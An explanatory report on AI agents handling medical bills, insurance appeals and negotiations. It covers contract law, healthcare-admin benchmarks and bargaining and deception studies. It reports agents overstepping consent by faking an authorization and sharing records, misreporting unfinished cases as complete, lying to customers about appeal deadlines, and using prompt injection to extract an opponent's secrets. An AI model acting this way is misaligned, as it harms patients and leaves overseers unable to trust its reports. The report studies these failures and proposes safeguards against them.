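A patient paying her own hospital bill can use a chatbot to prepare to negotiate. She asks the hospital for an itemized bill, and the chatbot explains the codes, looks for duplicate charges and compares the prices with what Medicare pays. It can then draft a letter proposing a lower amount. The patient needs to check the comparison, because a model may match a charge to the wrong code and produce a convincing but false complaint.

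Her position is weaker than the anesthesiologist's. She can't take the hospital to arbitration under the procedure he uses, so the hospital can refuse her offer or ignore it. She has more leverage if she finds an error than if she only shows that the price is high.

Evidence that chatbots lower bills is harder to find than evidence that they help with appeals. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* mentions Sheer Health and Counterforce Health but reports no case in which either persuaded a hospital to cut its price. Sheer Health helped get a back surgery approved, but that dispute was over coverage, so it doesn't show that a hospital would accept less money.

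### When two programs can make a contract

If the anesthesiologist's agent and the insurer's program agreed on a price, the agreement could bind both sides. The main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act also applies, including in New York. Texas and several other states bar insurers from leaving authorization denials to AI alone, but those laws cover permission for care rather than its price.

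The model law defines "electronic agent" broadly enough to include both simple ordering programs and language models. The Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 14*, allows two such agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from the people who program and use the software. The law applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and ordinary contract law still determines what the terms mean.

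The drafters also treated the program as a tool, so its actions count as those of the person or company using it. The anesthesiologist can't escape a deal just by saying the software made it. A human employee who exceeds her authority may still bind her employer if the other side reasonably believed she was acting within it. A court might reason the same way about a program, although a program isn't legally an agent as an employee is. The drafters also left room for courts to reconsider treating programs as tools as software became more autonomous.

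The rules on mistakes give more protection against human errors than against software errors. Someone who mistypes a figure while dealing with another party's program can cancel the deal if the program gave her no chance to correct the error, provided she reports it promptly and hasn't kept any benefit. This would help a patient who typed $5,000 instead of $500 into a hospital's automated payment system. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* appears to apply the same protection to purchases by a consumer's own AI agent. But the comment by the rules' drafters excludes errors made by the software itself, which fall under other rules.

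### If the agent accepts too little

Suppose that the anesthesiologist wants at least $1,500, the insurer's program offers $1,050, and his agent accepts. Whether he can get out of the deal depends on why the agent accepted and what the insurer knew:

| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| He gave the agent no minimum | The deal binds him, since the agent did what he set it up to do |
| He set a minimum of $1,500 but didn't tell the insurer | The deal probably binds him, because the insurer had no reason to doubt the agent's authority |
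| He told the insurer that an employee must approve anything below $1,500 | He probably has no deal until the employee approves |
| The offer changed from $1,050 to $1,500 in transmission, and the insurer skipped an agreed check that would have caught it | He can cancel if he followed the check himself |

An obvious error may also let him cancel the deal. If the two programs had been trading offers above $1,000 and his agent suddenly accepted $15, the insurer would have had reason to know something had gone wrong. Ordinary contract law sometimes lets the mistaken side cancel in that situation, unless that side had accepted the risk of a mistake. His argument would be much weaker at $1,050, which is a low but believable price.

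A medical practice does better to prevent its agent from making bad deals than to sue over them. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests confirmation prompts, limits on the size of a purchase, messages telling the other side what the agent is authorized to do, and logs of what it did. For medical bills, the spending limit becomes a minimum price, and it should come with a cap on the number of deals. Accepting $450 too little on one bill is a minor loss, but repeating the error on 2,000 similar bills before anyone notices would cost the practice $900,000. The practice could let the agent settle 20 bills a day and have an employee review them before it continues.

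It should check offers in arbitration even more carefully. If the agent enters $200 instead of $2,000 and nobody corrects it before the deadline, the arbitrator can award no more than the higher of the two offers. Courts can cancel an award on narrow grounds such as fraud or an arbitrator exceeding its powers, but those two grounds don't cover a misplaced digit in the doctor's own offer.

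## How reliably AI agents complete a disputed case in tests

In 2026, three research teams used simulated offices to test how often AI agents get a whole case right when settling medical bills or filing appeals. The best agents in the three tests completed 28.0%, 36.3% and 52.5% of the cases, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### A simulated hospital and insurer

In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 programs like those hospitals and insurers use and filled them with the records of 50 invented patients. An agent operates the programs through 87 MCP tools. It also gets a handbook of 1,290 documents on medical policies, insurance rules and office procedures, and has to find the ones it needs itself. The team wrote the handbook with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine.

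The 75 tasks come in three groups of 25. In the first, the agent works for the provider. It checks coverage, gathers evidence, submits an authorization request and answers the payer. In the second, the agent works for the payer and takes a request through nurse and doctor review to a decision and a letter. The third group covers care management, in which a nurse phones high-risk patients and tries to enroll them in a support program. These tasks involve no dispute with a payer, but they count towards the overall scores.

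The agent has 30 minutes per task and must pass two kinds of check. The first applies fixed rules to the simulator's records, for example to check whether the case ended in the right status with every required document attached. In the second, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judges the agent's reasoning, including whether the agent cited the right policy. The model judges each point three times, and the majority result counts. An agent that fails either check gets no credit for the task.

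### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Every agent tried every task three times. Pass@1 is the share of all runs that succeed, and pass^3 is the share of tasks on which all three runs succeed. For example, if an agent succeeds in three runs of one task, two of a second, one of a third and none of a fourth, its pass@1 is 50% (6 of 12 runs) and its pass^3 is 25% (1 of 4 tasks).

Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. These four had the highest pass@1:

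| Model | Overall pass@1 | Overall pass^3 | Provider tasks, pass@1 | Payer tasks, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 18.7% | 18.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.4% | 10.7% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 9.3% | 29.3% | 32.0% |

No combination reached 20% on pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 28.0% of runs, and its successes were concentrated in the same tasks. If each run had an independent 28% chance of success, all three would succeed on only 2% of tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 75 tasks (19%) every time, 15 once or twice, and 46 never. A hospital could safely give such an agent those 14 tasks if it could identify them in advance, but the test didn't examine whether it could.

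The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. The judge is from the same model family as the top three agents. When Chen and colleagues used a different judge, GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6's score fell to 21.8%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%.

One healthcare worker who had not helped build the test tried 15 of the tasks and completed 13, including all five provider tasks and four of the five payer tasks. This human baseline is small, but it suggests most of the tasks are feasible.

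### Wrong decisions, missed steps and unfinished cases

Chen and colleagues sorted all 5,886 failed runs by cause. They used fixed rules and summaries written by Claude, so the boundaries between causes are approximate. Leaving out care management, their counts give these shares:

| Main cause of failure | Provider tasks (1,952 failed runs) | Payer tasks (1,831 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgment or misread policy | 42% | 48% |
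| Missed a required step | 28% | 22% |
| Got stuck, ran out of time or refused to act | 21% | 11% |
| Used a tool wrongly | 8% | 18% |
| Software crash or invented fact | 1% | 2% |

More than half the failures on the provider's side had little to do with medicine. In one request for shoulder surgery, the agent had every fact it needed but left the form blank. When the simulator reported 16 missing fields, the agent recommended "next steps" and stopped. In a cataract case, an agent working for the payer described a nurse's review and a doctor's approval without having used any tools.

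Agents did worst when a case lacked information. Across all 30 combinations, agents on the provider's side succeeded in 37.8% of runs when the task was to submit a complete request, but in only 1.6% when they had to find missing documents and 2.2% when they had to get more evidence from the treating doctor. On the payer's side, agents succeeded in 31% of runs when the right answer was to approve, 17% when it was to deny, and 3% when it was to ask for more information.

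The payer in the colon case made the same mistake when it refused the first request instead of asking about the antibiotics. Nine of the provider tasks went unsolved in all 90 runs, so overly strict answer keys may explain part of the gap.

### Two agents on one case, and 25 cases in one session

The researchers also had two agents work on opposite sides of the same authorization, a setup they call an arena. They used GPT-5.5 on both sides because it had done best on the provider tasks, and they ran 23 of those tasks. Each agent had its own records and could reach the other only through the simulator's tools. A case passed only if both sides passed every check. No case passed in the arena, although the provider's agent had passed 30.4% of these tasks when working alone.

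Most of the cases stalled before the decision could be judged right or wrong. Chen and colleagues report that the provider's agent never submitted two of them, 18 never got a decision from the payer's doctor, and five failed the final judge. Those figures add up to 25 rather than 23, so either some cases are counted twice or one figure is wrong. The agents requested none of the five required peer-to-peer calls, but held two that no case required.

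The 0% result could be due to chance, so it is limited evidence that the agents interfere with each other. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the payer tasks. If the two sides failed independently, both would pass in about 10% of cases, or roughly two of the 23, and there would still be about a one in ten chance of no case in which both passed. The 18 cases without a doctor's decision are more informative because they show where an automated exchange is likely to get stuck.

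In another experiment, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each received all 25 tasks of a group in a single session. Their average success rate was 3.8%, and neither agent submitted any requests on the provider tasks. In the sessions the researchers inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at once, saved partial work and finished few. Opus 4.7 did this even though it never reached the limit on how much text it could work with at once. Hospitals can avoid the problem by starting a new session for each case, so the low success rate reflects the setup more than the agents' abilities.

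### Why one wrong step can cost the case

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) scored AI agents on single steps as well as whole tasks. The agents clicked through imitations of a hospital record system, two payers' websites and a fax service. The 135 tasks contain 1,698 checks, an average of 12.6 per task, and an agent had to pass every check in a task to complete it. GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of the checks but completed only 27% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 36.3%, but only 25.0% of the 60 tasks on appeals and denials.

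If an agent does each step correctly with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting *n* steps right is

*q*ⁿ.

For GPT-5.4, with a step score of 82.8% and 12.6 steps, the formula gives a success rate of 9%. The agent's actual rate was three times as high, partly because tasks vary in length and partly because errors tend to cluster in the same tasks. The formula still explains how an agent can score well on individual steps but poorly on whole cases.

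An error matters less if the agent can still repair it. Suppose it catches and fixes a share *c* of its errors before they count. Its chance of completing the case becomes

[1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ.

A person needs 21 steps for the average χ-Bench task. For a case of that length:

| Steps done correctly at first | Chance of success with no repairs | Chance if the agent fixes 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
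| 90% | 11% | 65% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |
| 99% | 81% | 96% |

In χ-Bench, an agent can't edit or repeat a step once it has submitted a case or passed it to the next reviewer. In a real office, a doctor can still supply a missing fact in a peer-to-peer call or an appeal, although the patient has to wait. But some mistakes, such as missing an appeal deadline or accepting a low price, are nearly irreversible in real life too. A check is more useful just before a step that is hard to undo than after it, provided that the person checking reads the file.

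Bedi and colleagues found that the agents in HealthAdminBench seldom went back for a fact they had missed, often avoided downloading and attaching files, and forgot details they could have saved in a notepad.

A small open model completed 17% of 35 test tasks before training and 40% after training on 100 other tasks. But the training and test tasks used the same imitation websites, so the gain may be smaller on a real payer's site, which can change without notice. Five of the researchers work for Kinetic Systems, the company the trained model is named after.

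### The right result by a forbidden route

A patient's agent can get her the care she needs and still harm her, for example by sharing her records without consent. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested for this with 47 simulated cases based on real ones, with identifying details removed. In one case, a patient with both Medicare and Medicaid needs a walker, and the agent has up to 150 actions to find out which plan pays, get a prescription and order the walker. Some cases concern food, housing or transport rather than insurance.

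A fixed program checks each action as the agent takes it. The agent must have permission, use only facts supported by a source it has already confirmed, and avoid anything the case prohibits. It earns a "strict pass" only if it reaches every required outcome without breaking any of these rules. A language model translates the agent's messages for the simulator, but it can't change the facts or the grade.

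| Model | Reached every outcome | Strict pass | Strict pass in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 27.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% | 31.9% |

Across all 14 models, agents reached every outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, and broke a rule in 254 of those 921. Most often they acted without a permission they needed, usually the patient's consent. In one case, a man wanted a mobility scooter and let Opus 5 contact his primary care office. The agent ticked a box stating that he had reviewed how to withdraw his consent, which it had never discussed with him. It then gave his date of birth and member number to a wheelchair clinic he hadn't authorized. All 16 runs that reached every outcome in this case included a false authorization on the consent form.

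A grade based only on results would have counted those 16 runs as successes. The success rates that appeal services advertise have the same weakness, since they count reversed denials regardless of how the service obtained them.

Agents often report that a case is complete when it isn't. Vasudevan and colleagues found 717 final reports that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of them (32%) were wrong. Of the runs that fell short, 71% ended because the agent closed the case with work still to do. An office would therefore have to confirm with the payer or supplier that the job was done.

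Agents did far better when they were given a tested plan for each case. Gemini 3.7 Flash's strict pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and Muse Spark 1.2's rose from 44.0% to 97.2%. A general checklist would probably help less, because the agents already had 15 guides to common procedures. Someone who can write a plan for a specific case has already done much of the work on it.

### Newer models and real offices

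Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for completed tasks in both χ-Bench and HealthAdminBench, and Anthropic has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* reports a new high for Opus 4.8 on χ-Bench but doesn't give the score. Anthropic has run later models on its own version of HealthAdminBench, with one try per task and Claude grading some of the answers. According to Steel.dev's results page, *HealthAdminBench*, Anthropic says these scores aren't directly comparable with the published ones.

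BABA-Bench may be easier than χ-Bench and HealthAdminBench, so its higher top score doesn't by itself show that newer models are better at this work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model in all three tests, completed 7% of the tasks in χ-Bench, 12% in HealthAdminBench and 14% in BABA-Bench. BABA-Bench also has no human baseline.

The companies behind two of the tests have an interest in the results. The AI company actAVA announced its test, χ-Bench, in a press release headed *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026). The release refers to "real clinical cases", although the patients are invented. BABA-Bench has three authors, all from a company called Baba. A firm that builds healthcare agents may benefit if general-purpose models look unreliable, though actAVA has published its simulator and tasks so that others can check them.

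Simulated offices are easier than real ones in some ways. HealthAdminBench leaves out login codes and session timeouts, and simulated patients can supply only the facts written into the case. But the scoring is stricter than an office would be. An agent that fills in an appeal correctly but leaves out one scan fails the task, even though a clerk who noticed could attach the scan in a minute and still save most of the time the appeal would have taken. None of the three tests measured how much staff time an agent saves once someone has checked and finished its work.

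## How AI agents behave when they bargain against each other

The tests in simulated offices measured whether an agent can finish a case. An insurer or hospital that lets its agent deal directly with the other side's agent also needs to know what terms its agent will accept, what it will give away and whether it will tell the truth. Most researchers have studied these questions with ordinary goods, such as factory orders, used bicycles and books. Their results are a fair guide to bargaining over an out-of-network bill, where the two sides haggle, but a poorer guide to disputes over coverage or codes, which the patient's record and the plan's criteria ought to settle.

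### What the two sides divide

Suppose the anesthesiologist and the insurer both expect an arbitrator to award $1,500, and arbitration would cost each of them $300 in fees and staff time. The anesthesiologist would then accept any settlement above $1,200, and the insurer would pay anything below $1,800. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. The $600 between them is the surplus, which here is the combined cost of the arbitration they avoid by settling. A settlement of $1,350 would give the anesthesiologist $150 of the surplus and the insurer $450.

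Bargaining gets harder when one side knows something the other doesn't. The doctor may know that the case was unusually difficult and that an arbitrator would probably award him $2,100, which raises the minimum he'll accept to $1,800. The insurer can't tell whether the case is hard or ordinary. If it offers $1,250, a doctor with a hard case would refuse. A doctor with an ordinary case might accept, but he could also refuse, hoping that the insurer will think his case is hard and raise its offer. The insurer learns something from a refusal only if a delay would hurt the doctor enough to discourage this bluff.

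Economists' usual benchmark for this kind of bargaining is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best offers it can given its beliefs about the other, and correctly updates those beliefs after every offer and reply. Researchers can use it to predict the price, the number of rounds and each side's share, then compare an agent's behavior with the prediction.

### Nine models and a supply contract

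Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, made that comparison in 9,840 negotiations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and they get nothing if they fail. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Both agents know all the other figures, can send messages with their offers, and have instructions to refuse any deal that loses money.

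In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the first-best surplus, the most the two sides could have earned together. In χ-Bench, by contrast, no case passed when two agents worked on opposite sides. This was probably in large part because the agents had to find documents and follow procedures rather than just choose numbers.

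The supply-chain agents bargained for 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. One reason is that sellers who went first tended to propose about 60 units, which is midway between high and low demand and suits neither kind of buyer. Liang and Xu penalized delay by reducing both sides' profits with each extra round. After that penalty, the agents kept 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark.

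The penalty is a stress test, not a measurement of the harm from delay, since programs can trade three offers in seconds. In the 30-business-day negotiation over a medical bill, extra rounds would matter mainly if a person had to approve each offer or the agents let the period run out.

The three models in the weakest tier also accepted terms that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions forbade it. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero in the top tier. A fixed minimum price would protect a medical practice from such deals. Protecting a patient is harder, because no one can put a price on the harm of getting 12 therapy sessions when she needs 18.

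### Who gets the larger share

Liang and Xu also paired the three companies' strongest models with each other. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus for each pairing. The figure for GPT-5.2 selling to Qwen3-Max follows from the averages they report:

| Seller | Gemini 3 Pro buys | GPT-5.2 buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 38% | 59% |
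| Qwen3-Max | 79% | 66% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max got more than the other two models as a buyer and less as a seller, whichever model it bargained against. All three are top-tier models, so general ability doesn't explain this pattern, and the experiment can't show which part of their training does. When two models from the same company bargained, the stronger one did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when it sold to GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5 mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2.

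Insurers and doctors can't choose a model from the table alone. In the experiment the buyer had the private information, whereas in a billing dispute the doctor, who is the seller, usually knows more about the case. AI companies also replace their models often. A practice would do better to test an agent in the role it will play and repeat the test after every upgrade.

The split also depended heavily on how quickly delay reduced each side's profits. The buyer got 40% of the surplus when its own profits shrank quickly and the seller's slowly, and 71% when the reverse was true. The benchmark predicts 13% and 91%, so the agents divided the surplus more evenly than expected.

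An insurer holding the money can usually wait longer than a small practice with salaries to pay, but the practice can instruct its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. This might work less well than the experiment suggests. Each agent in the experiment knew the other's patience for certain, while a real insurer could judge the practice's patience by looking up how quickly it settled earlier bills.

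The agents' tendency to settle near the middle would be a fault in a dispute over codes. In the colon case, they might settle at $29,200, halfway between the $20,000 the insurer paid and the $38,400 the hospital billed. But the patient either had sepsis or didn't, and no type of stay in the example has that price. If she owes 20%, she would pay $5,840 under a compromise she took no part in. The insurer and the hospital might both be pleased to avoid an appeal, because neither agent counts her costs in the surplus.

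### When one side has the stronger agent

In December 2025 Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then bargained in ordinary language, with $100 each to spend, and never checked back with the employees. In the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

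Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time, without telling participants how the versions differed. Two of the four markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. When Anthropic compared prices for the same items across versions, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price in these markets was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

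The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview. Anthropic found that the instructions themselves had no significant effect.

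A second experiment produced a similar result. In September 2026, 201 Anthropic employees at six offices exchanged books through agents. The company told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to try to make sure everyone else also got a book they liked. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* reports that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, a ruthless agent scored 0.02 higher than a cooperative one, while an Opus agent scored 0.12 higher than a Haiku agent. The scores depended on Claude's ranking of the books, so they may not match how much people wanted each book.

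Anthropic sells both models and charges more for Opus, so it benefits if customers believe that the better model gets the better deal. The participants were also Anthropic employees, trading cheap goods with colleagues. Still, the finding that people didn't notice a weak agent doesn't obviously help Anthropic sell Opus. Liang and Xu, who don't work for an AI company, also found that the stronger of two models from the same company gets more.

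Instructions may still matter, despite the results of these two experiments. Anthropic mostly varied the agents' attitude, whereas the supply-chain experiment varied how much an agent lost by waiting, and this changed the results a great deal. A doctor may gain more by giving his agent a well-chosen minimum price and a reason to be patient than by telling it to be tough.

A patient who uses a free chatbot against an insurer's best model could be at a disadvantage without knowing it, like the Haiku users. In a market, a stronger agent moves money from one person to the other, but in an appeal it may find the clinic note that proves the antibiotics failed, which leads to a more accurate decision. A weaker agent may miss the note, but a human reviewer who reads the whole record can still find it.

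### Warm agents and manipulative ones

Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues ran a far larger test as an open competition at MIT. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people wrote instructions for agents, which then held 182,812 negotiations with each other over matters such as job contracts and leases. Liang and Xu say the competition pointed to the instructions as a main cause of differences in the results. The contestants could design a whole strategy rather than choose between two attitudes, so this finding contradicts Anthropic's less than it seems to.

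Warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report that attributes the finding to MIT's business school. The report doesn't say whether the warm agents won better terms, closed more deals or both. In the book exchange the ruthless agents did slightly better, so warmth probably doesn't help in every kind of negotiation.

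The tone of an appeal shouldn't affect whether an insurer covers an operation. If the insurer's model favors polite appeals over angry ones, patients with the same illness will get different decisions. An insurer could test for this by attaching letters in different tones to the same closed cases and comparing the model's recommendations.

One of the most effective agents in the competition hid instructions in its messages to make the other agent reveal private information, according to Clubic. This technique, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the other side's messages as text, and may fail to tell them apart. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes the tactic only as an attempt. Neither account gives its success rate.

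In a dispute over a bill, the most valuable secret is the other side's reservation value, the worst price it would accept. An insurer that learned the anesthesiologist would take $1,200 would have no reason to offer him $1,500. The practice can reduce this risk by keeping the figure from the agent that talks to the insurer. A separate program that doesn't read the insurer's messages could hold the minimum and report only whether an offer is high enough. The insurer might still guess the figure from a long series of refusals, so the practice would also need to limit the number of offers.

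Claims and appeals contain much more text than a price negotiation, and an insurer's model may read all of it, including attached records written by third parties. A hidden instruction in this text could try to get a claim approved rather than extract a secret. It could also harm a patient by getting her own agent to disclose a condition unrelated to the claim. Software can treat all outside text as evidence rather than instructions, and give the model that reads it no power to approve requests or send out records. This would limit the damage but wouldn't stop a manipulated model from writing a misleading summary for the human reviewer.

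### Lying when the agent knows the truth

In the supply-chain experiment, buyers with high demand presented themselves as low-demand buyers in about 14% of their turns, by the researchers' classification. Some concealment of this kind is normal in bargaining, and businesses expect each other to bluff about how much a deal is worth to them. But a hospital that misstated a diagnosis to get a higher payment would be upcoding, and a patient could lose her treatment if an insurer misstated her rights.

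An agent can make a false statement by mistake, so a test for lying must first establish that the agent knew the truth. For *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers at Notre Dame and three other universities wrote 112 customer-service cases in eight fields, including health insurance claims. Each case has a written policy, a customer's record and a request. In 64 of them, the policy entitles the customer to what she asks for.

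The researchers first showed each model the policy and the record, told it that nothing was at stake, and asked whether the customer was entitled to the remedy. When the customer was entitled, they scored the case for lying only if the model had answered this question correctly. The models whose results they list individually answered correctly in 89% to 100% of the cases where the customer was entitled.

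Each model then handled the conversations as the company's agent, under three sets of instructions:

- In the control, the agent had to resolve the request accurately.
- In the uninstructed condition, a private note gave it a business reason to avoid the outcome the customer was owed, without mentioning lies.
- In the instructed condition, the note told it to deny the entitlement and make up a reason, and included sample replies.

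Another AI agent played the customer and could look up the policy. GPT-5.1 judged the conversations and had to quote the agent's exact words for each false statement. Human judges also assessed 60 conversations and rejected about 9% of the lies GPT-5.1 had flagged.

The agents lied in at most 2.1% of the control conversations. Across all 18 models, the average was about 24% in the uninstructed condition and 69% in the instructed one, but the models varied widely. These rates are for customers who began with a medium level of trust:

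| Model | Uninstructed | Instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 86% |

MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about equally often when asked to, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro often lied without being asked. A test in which models are always asked to lie would miss this difference. The rates are averages over all eight fields, so the rates for insurance could differ.

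One false statement from the insurance cases would be especially harmful. A customer's insurer has refused to pay for an MRI scan, and she asks whether she can appeal. Claude Sonnet 5, under instructions to deceive, replies that the plan has an appeals process but falsely claims that the deadline for her scan has passed. If she believes the agent and does nothing, the real deadline will pass and she will lose her right to have anyone check the refusal.

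The label "uninstructed" slightly understates the role of the models' instructions. In the refund cases, the private note included an instruction to avoid paying cash "by any means available to you in the conversation", which a model could take as permission to lie. A company that gave its agent only a savings target might see fewer lies.

The first check also covers only the entitlement. The researchers would still count a lie if an agent admitted that the customer was owed a refund but then invented a fee. They therefore recalculated the rates for 15 models, counting only lies in conversations where the agent never disclosed what the customer was owed. The uninstructed rate fell from 21.9% to 14.7% and the instructed rate from 63.3% to 52.1%.

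But they didn't count silence as lying. An agent that never mentioned the right to appeal would pass as honest, even though the patient might be no better off than if the agent had lied. An insurer testing its own agent should therefore also measure how often it tells patients about their options without being asked.

Customers who trusted the company were easier to deceive. Among the 11 models that lied most readily in the uninstructed condition, lies succeeded about 18% of the time with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. The customers were simulated, so these figures aren't estimates for real patients, but they suggest that a hospital's agent would be harder to mislead if it looked up the deadline every time. A sick person talking to her insurer's chatbot may not think to check the deadline.

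Training can reduce lying, at least in a small model. After researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations that ended with customers getting what they were owed, its rate of uninstructed lying fell from 51% to 40%, which is still far too high for an agent that talks to patients.

### What a protocol can verify

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose placing a program between two bargaining agents to inspect each message before passing it on. They point out that the protocols A2A and MCP carry messages without checking whether the negotiation is fair or follows any rules. The program would send back, for example, an offer made out of turn or one that tried to change the deadline.

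Agents can use commitments to stop a bidder from changing its bid after seeing the others. Each agent first submits a commitment, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the bid and a secret number. Once all the commitments are in, each agent reveals its bid and secret number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the bid is the same. A doctor and an insurer could exchange final offers this way before arbitration.

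In their main test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other agent had the opposite preferences. If each took all of the good it preferred, their combined value would be 400 points, whereas splitting both goods evenly would give only 300. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials under each set of rules with two Llama models:

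| Rules | Llama 3.1 8B: agreed | Llama 3.1 8B: share of best total | Llama 4 Scout: agreed | Llama 4 Scout: share of best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90% | 75% | 93% | 76% |
| Fixed message format | 100% | 76% | 100% | 84% |
| Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78% | 100% | 83% |

The shares count only trials that ended in agreement. The 90% is probably too low because the scoring program missed two deals the agents had made. The format helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades. The checks added little to either model's average but made the smaller model's results more consistent. With 30 trials per row, the differences in agreement rates could be due to chance.

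A second test used an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. With both models, the agent that valued the item most won every time. But Llama 4 Scout bid its true value in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. An agent may therefore misstate its value even when it can't gain by doing so, and even when the right agent wins. In a third test, three agents had to divide up five tasks, and they reached an agreement in one of 24 attempts.

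A protocol like this could prevent some false statements in a claims dispute but not others:

| Statement | What could verify it |
|---|---|
| "The deadline for your appeal has passed" | A date that the insurer's system fixed when it issued the denial |
| "We accept your offer of $1,500" | A signed message that refers to that offer |
| "We can't go above $1,200" | Nothing, since it may be a bluff |
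| "All three courses of antibiotics failed" | The record if it is complete, or else the doctor or the patient |
| "The patient never had sepsis" | A clinician, once both sides have agreed on a definition |

The false deadline in the MRI case is among the easiest false statements to stop. If every denial carried its appeal deadline as a data field, a program could check the agent's reply against that field and block the message if the dates differed. Statements in the most expensive disputes are usually the hardest to verify, because they depend on medical judgment. A signature on the hospital's claim would prove who diagnosed sepsis and when, but not whether the diagnosis was correct.

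### Loyalty to one side, honesty to both

Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers fight for a client while respecting a fair outcome, the Financial Times reported. According to NDTV Profit, the company is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The norms would cover how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should trust other agents. Realtid adds that the company is preparing to go public with agents central to its strategy, so it has a strong interest in rules that make people comfortable using them. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

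The book exchange shows why loyalty and fairness can conflict. An agent that accepts a worse book so that a stranger gets a good one is kind to the stranger but leaves its owner worse off. A patient would have reason to be angry if her agent gave up six of her therapy sessions to be reasonable to the insurer. Her agent should press for everything the plan covers. It doesn't need to be fair by meeting the insurer halfway, since the plan's criteria already limit what she can get.

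The patient's agent should still be honest, because a false statement in an appeal undermines the decision and may harm her later. If the agent overstates how many drugs she has tried, another doctor may rely on the record and skip one that would have worked. Lawyers, similarly, may argue a weak case as strongly as they can but may not lie about the facts.

A buyer of a used bicycle owes the seller little beyond honesty, but an insurer deciding on coverage is dealing with its own member. The patients suing Cigna argue that it had a duty to run their plan in the members' interest. Telling the insurer's agent to be ruthless might be acceptable when it bargains with an out-of-network doctor over money, but it would be hard to defend when the decision is whether a member gets an operation. In that decision, the agent's task is to apply the criteria correctly, even when that costs the insurer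 more.

A hospital's agent doesn't always represent the patient, since a more expensive billing code can raise her share of the bill. The hospital could tell her when its agent is acting only for the hospital, so she knows to get advice elsewhere.

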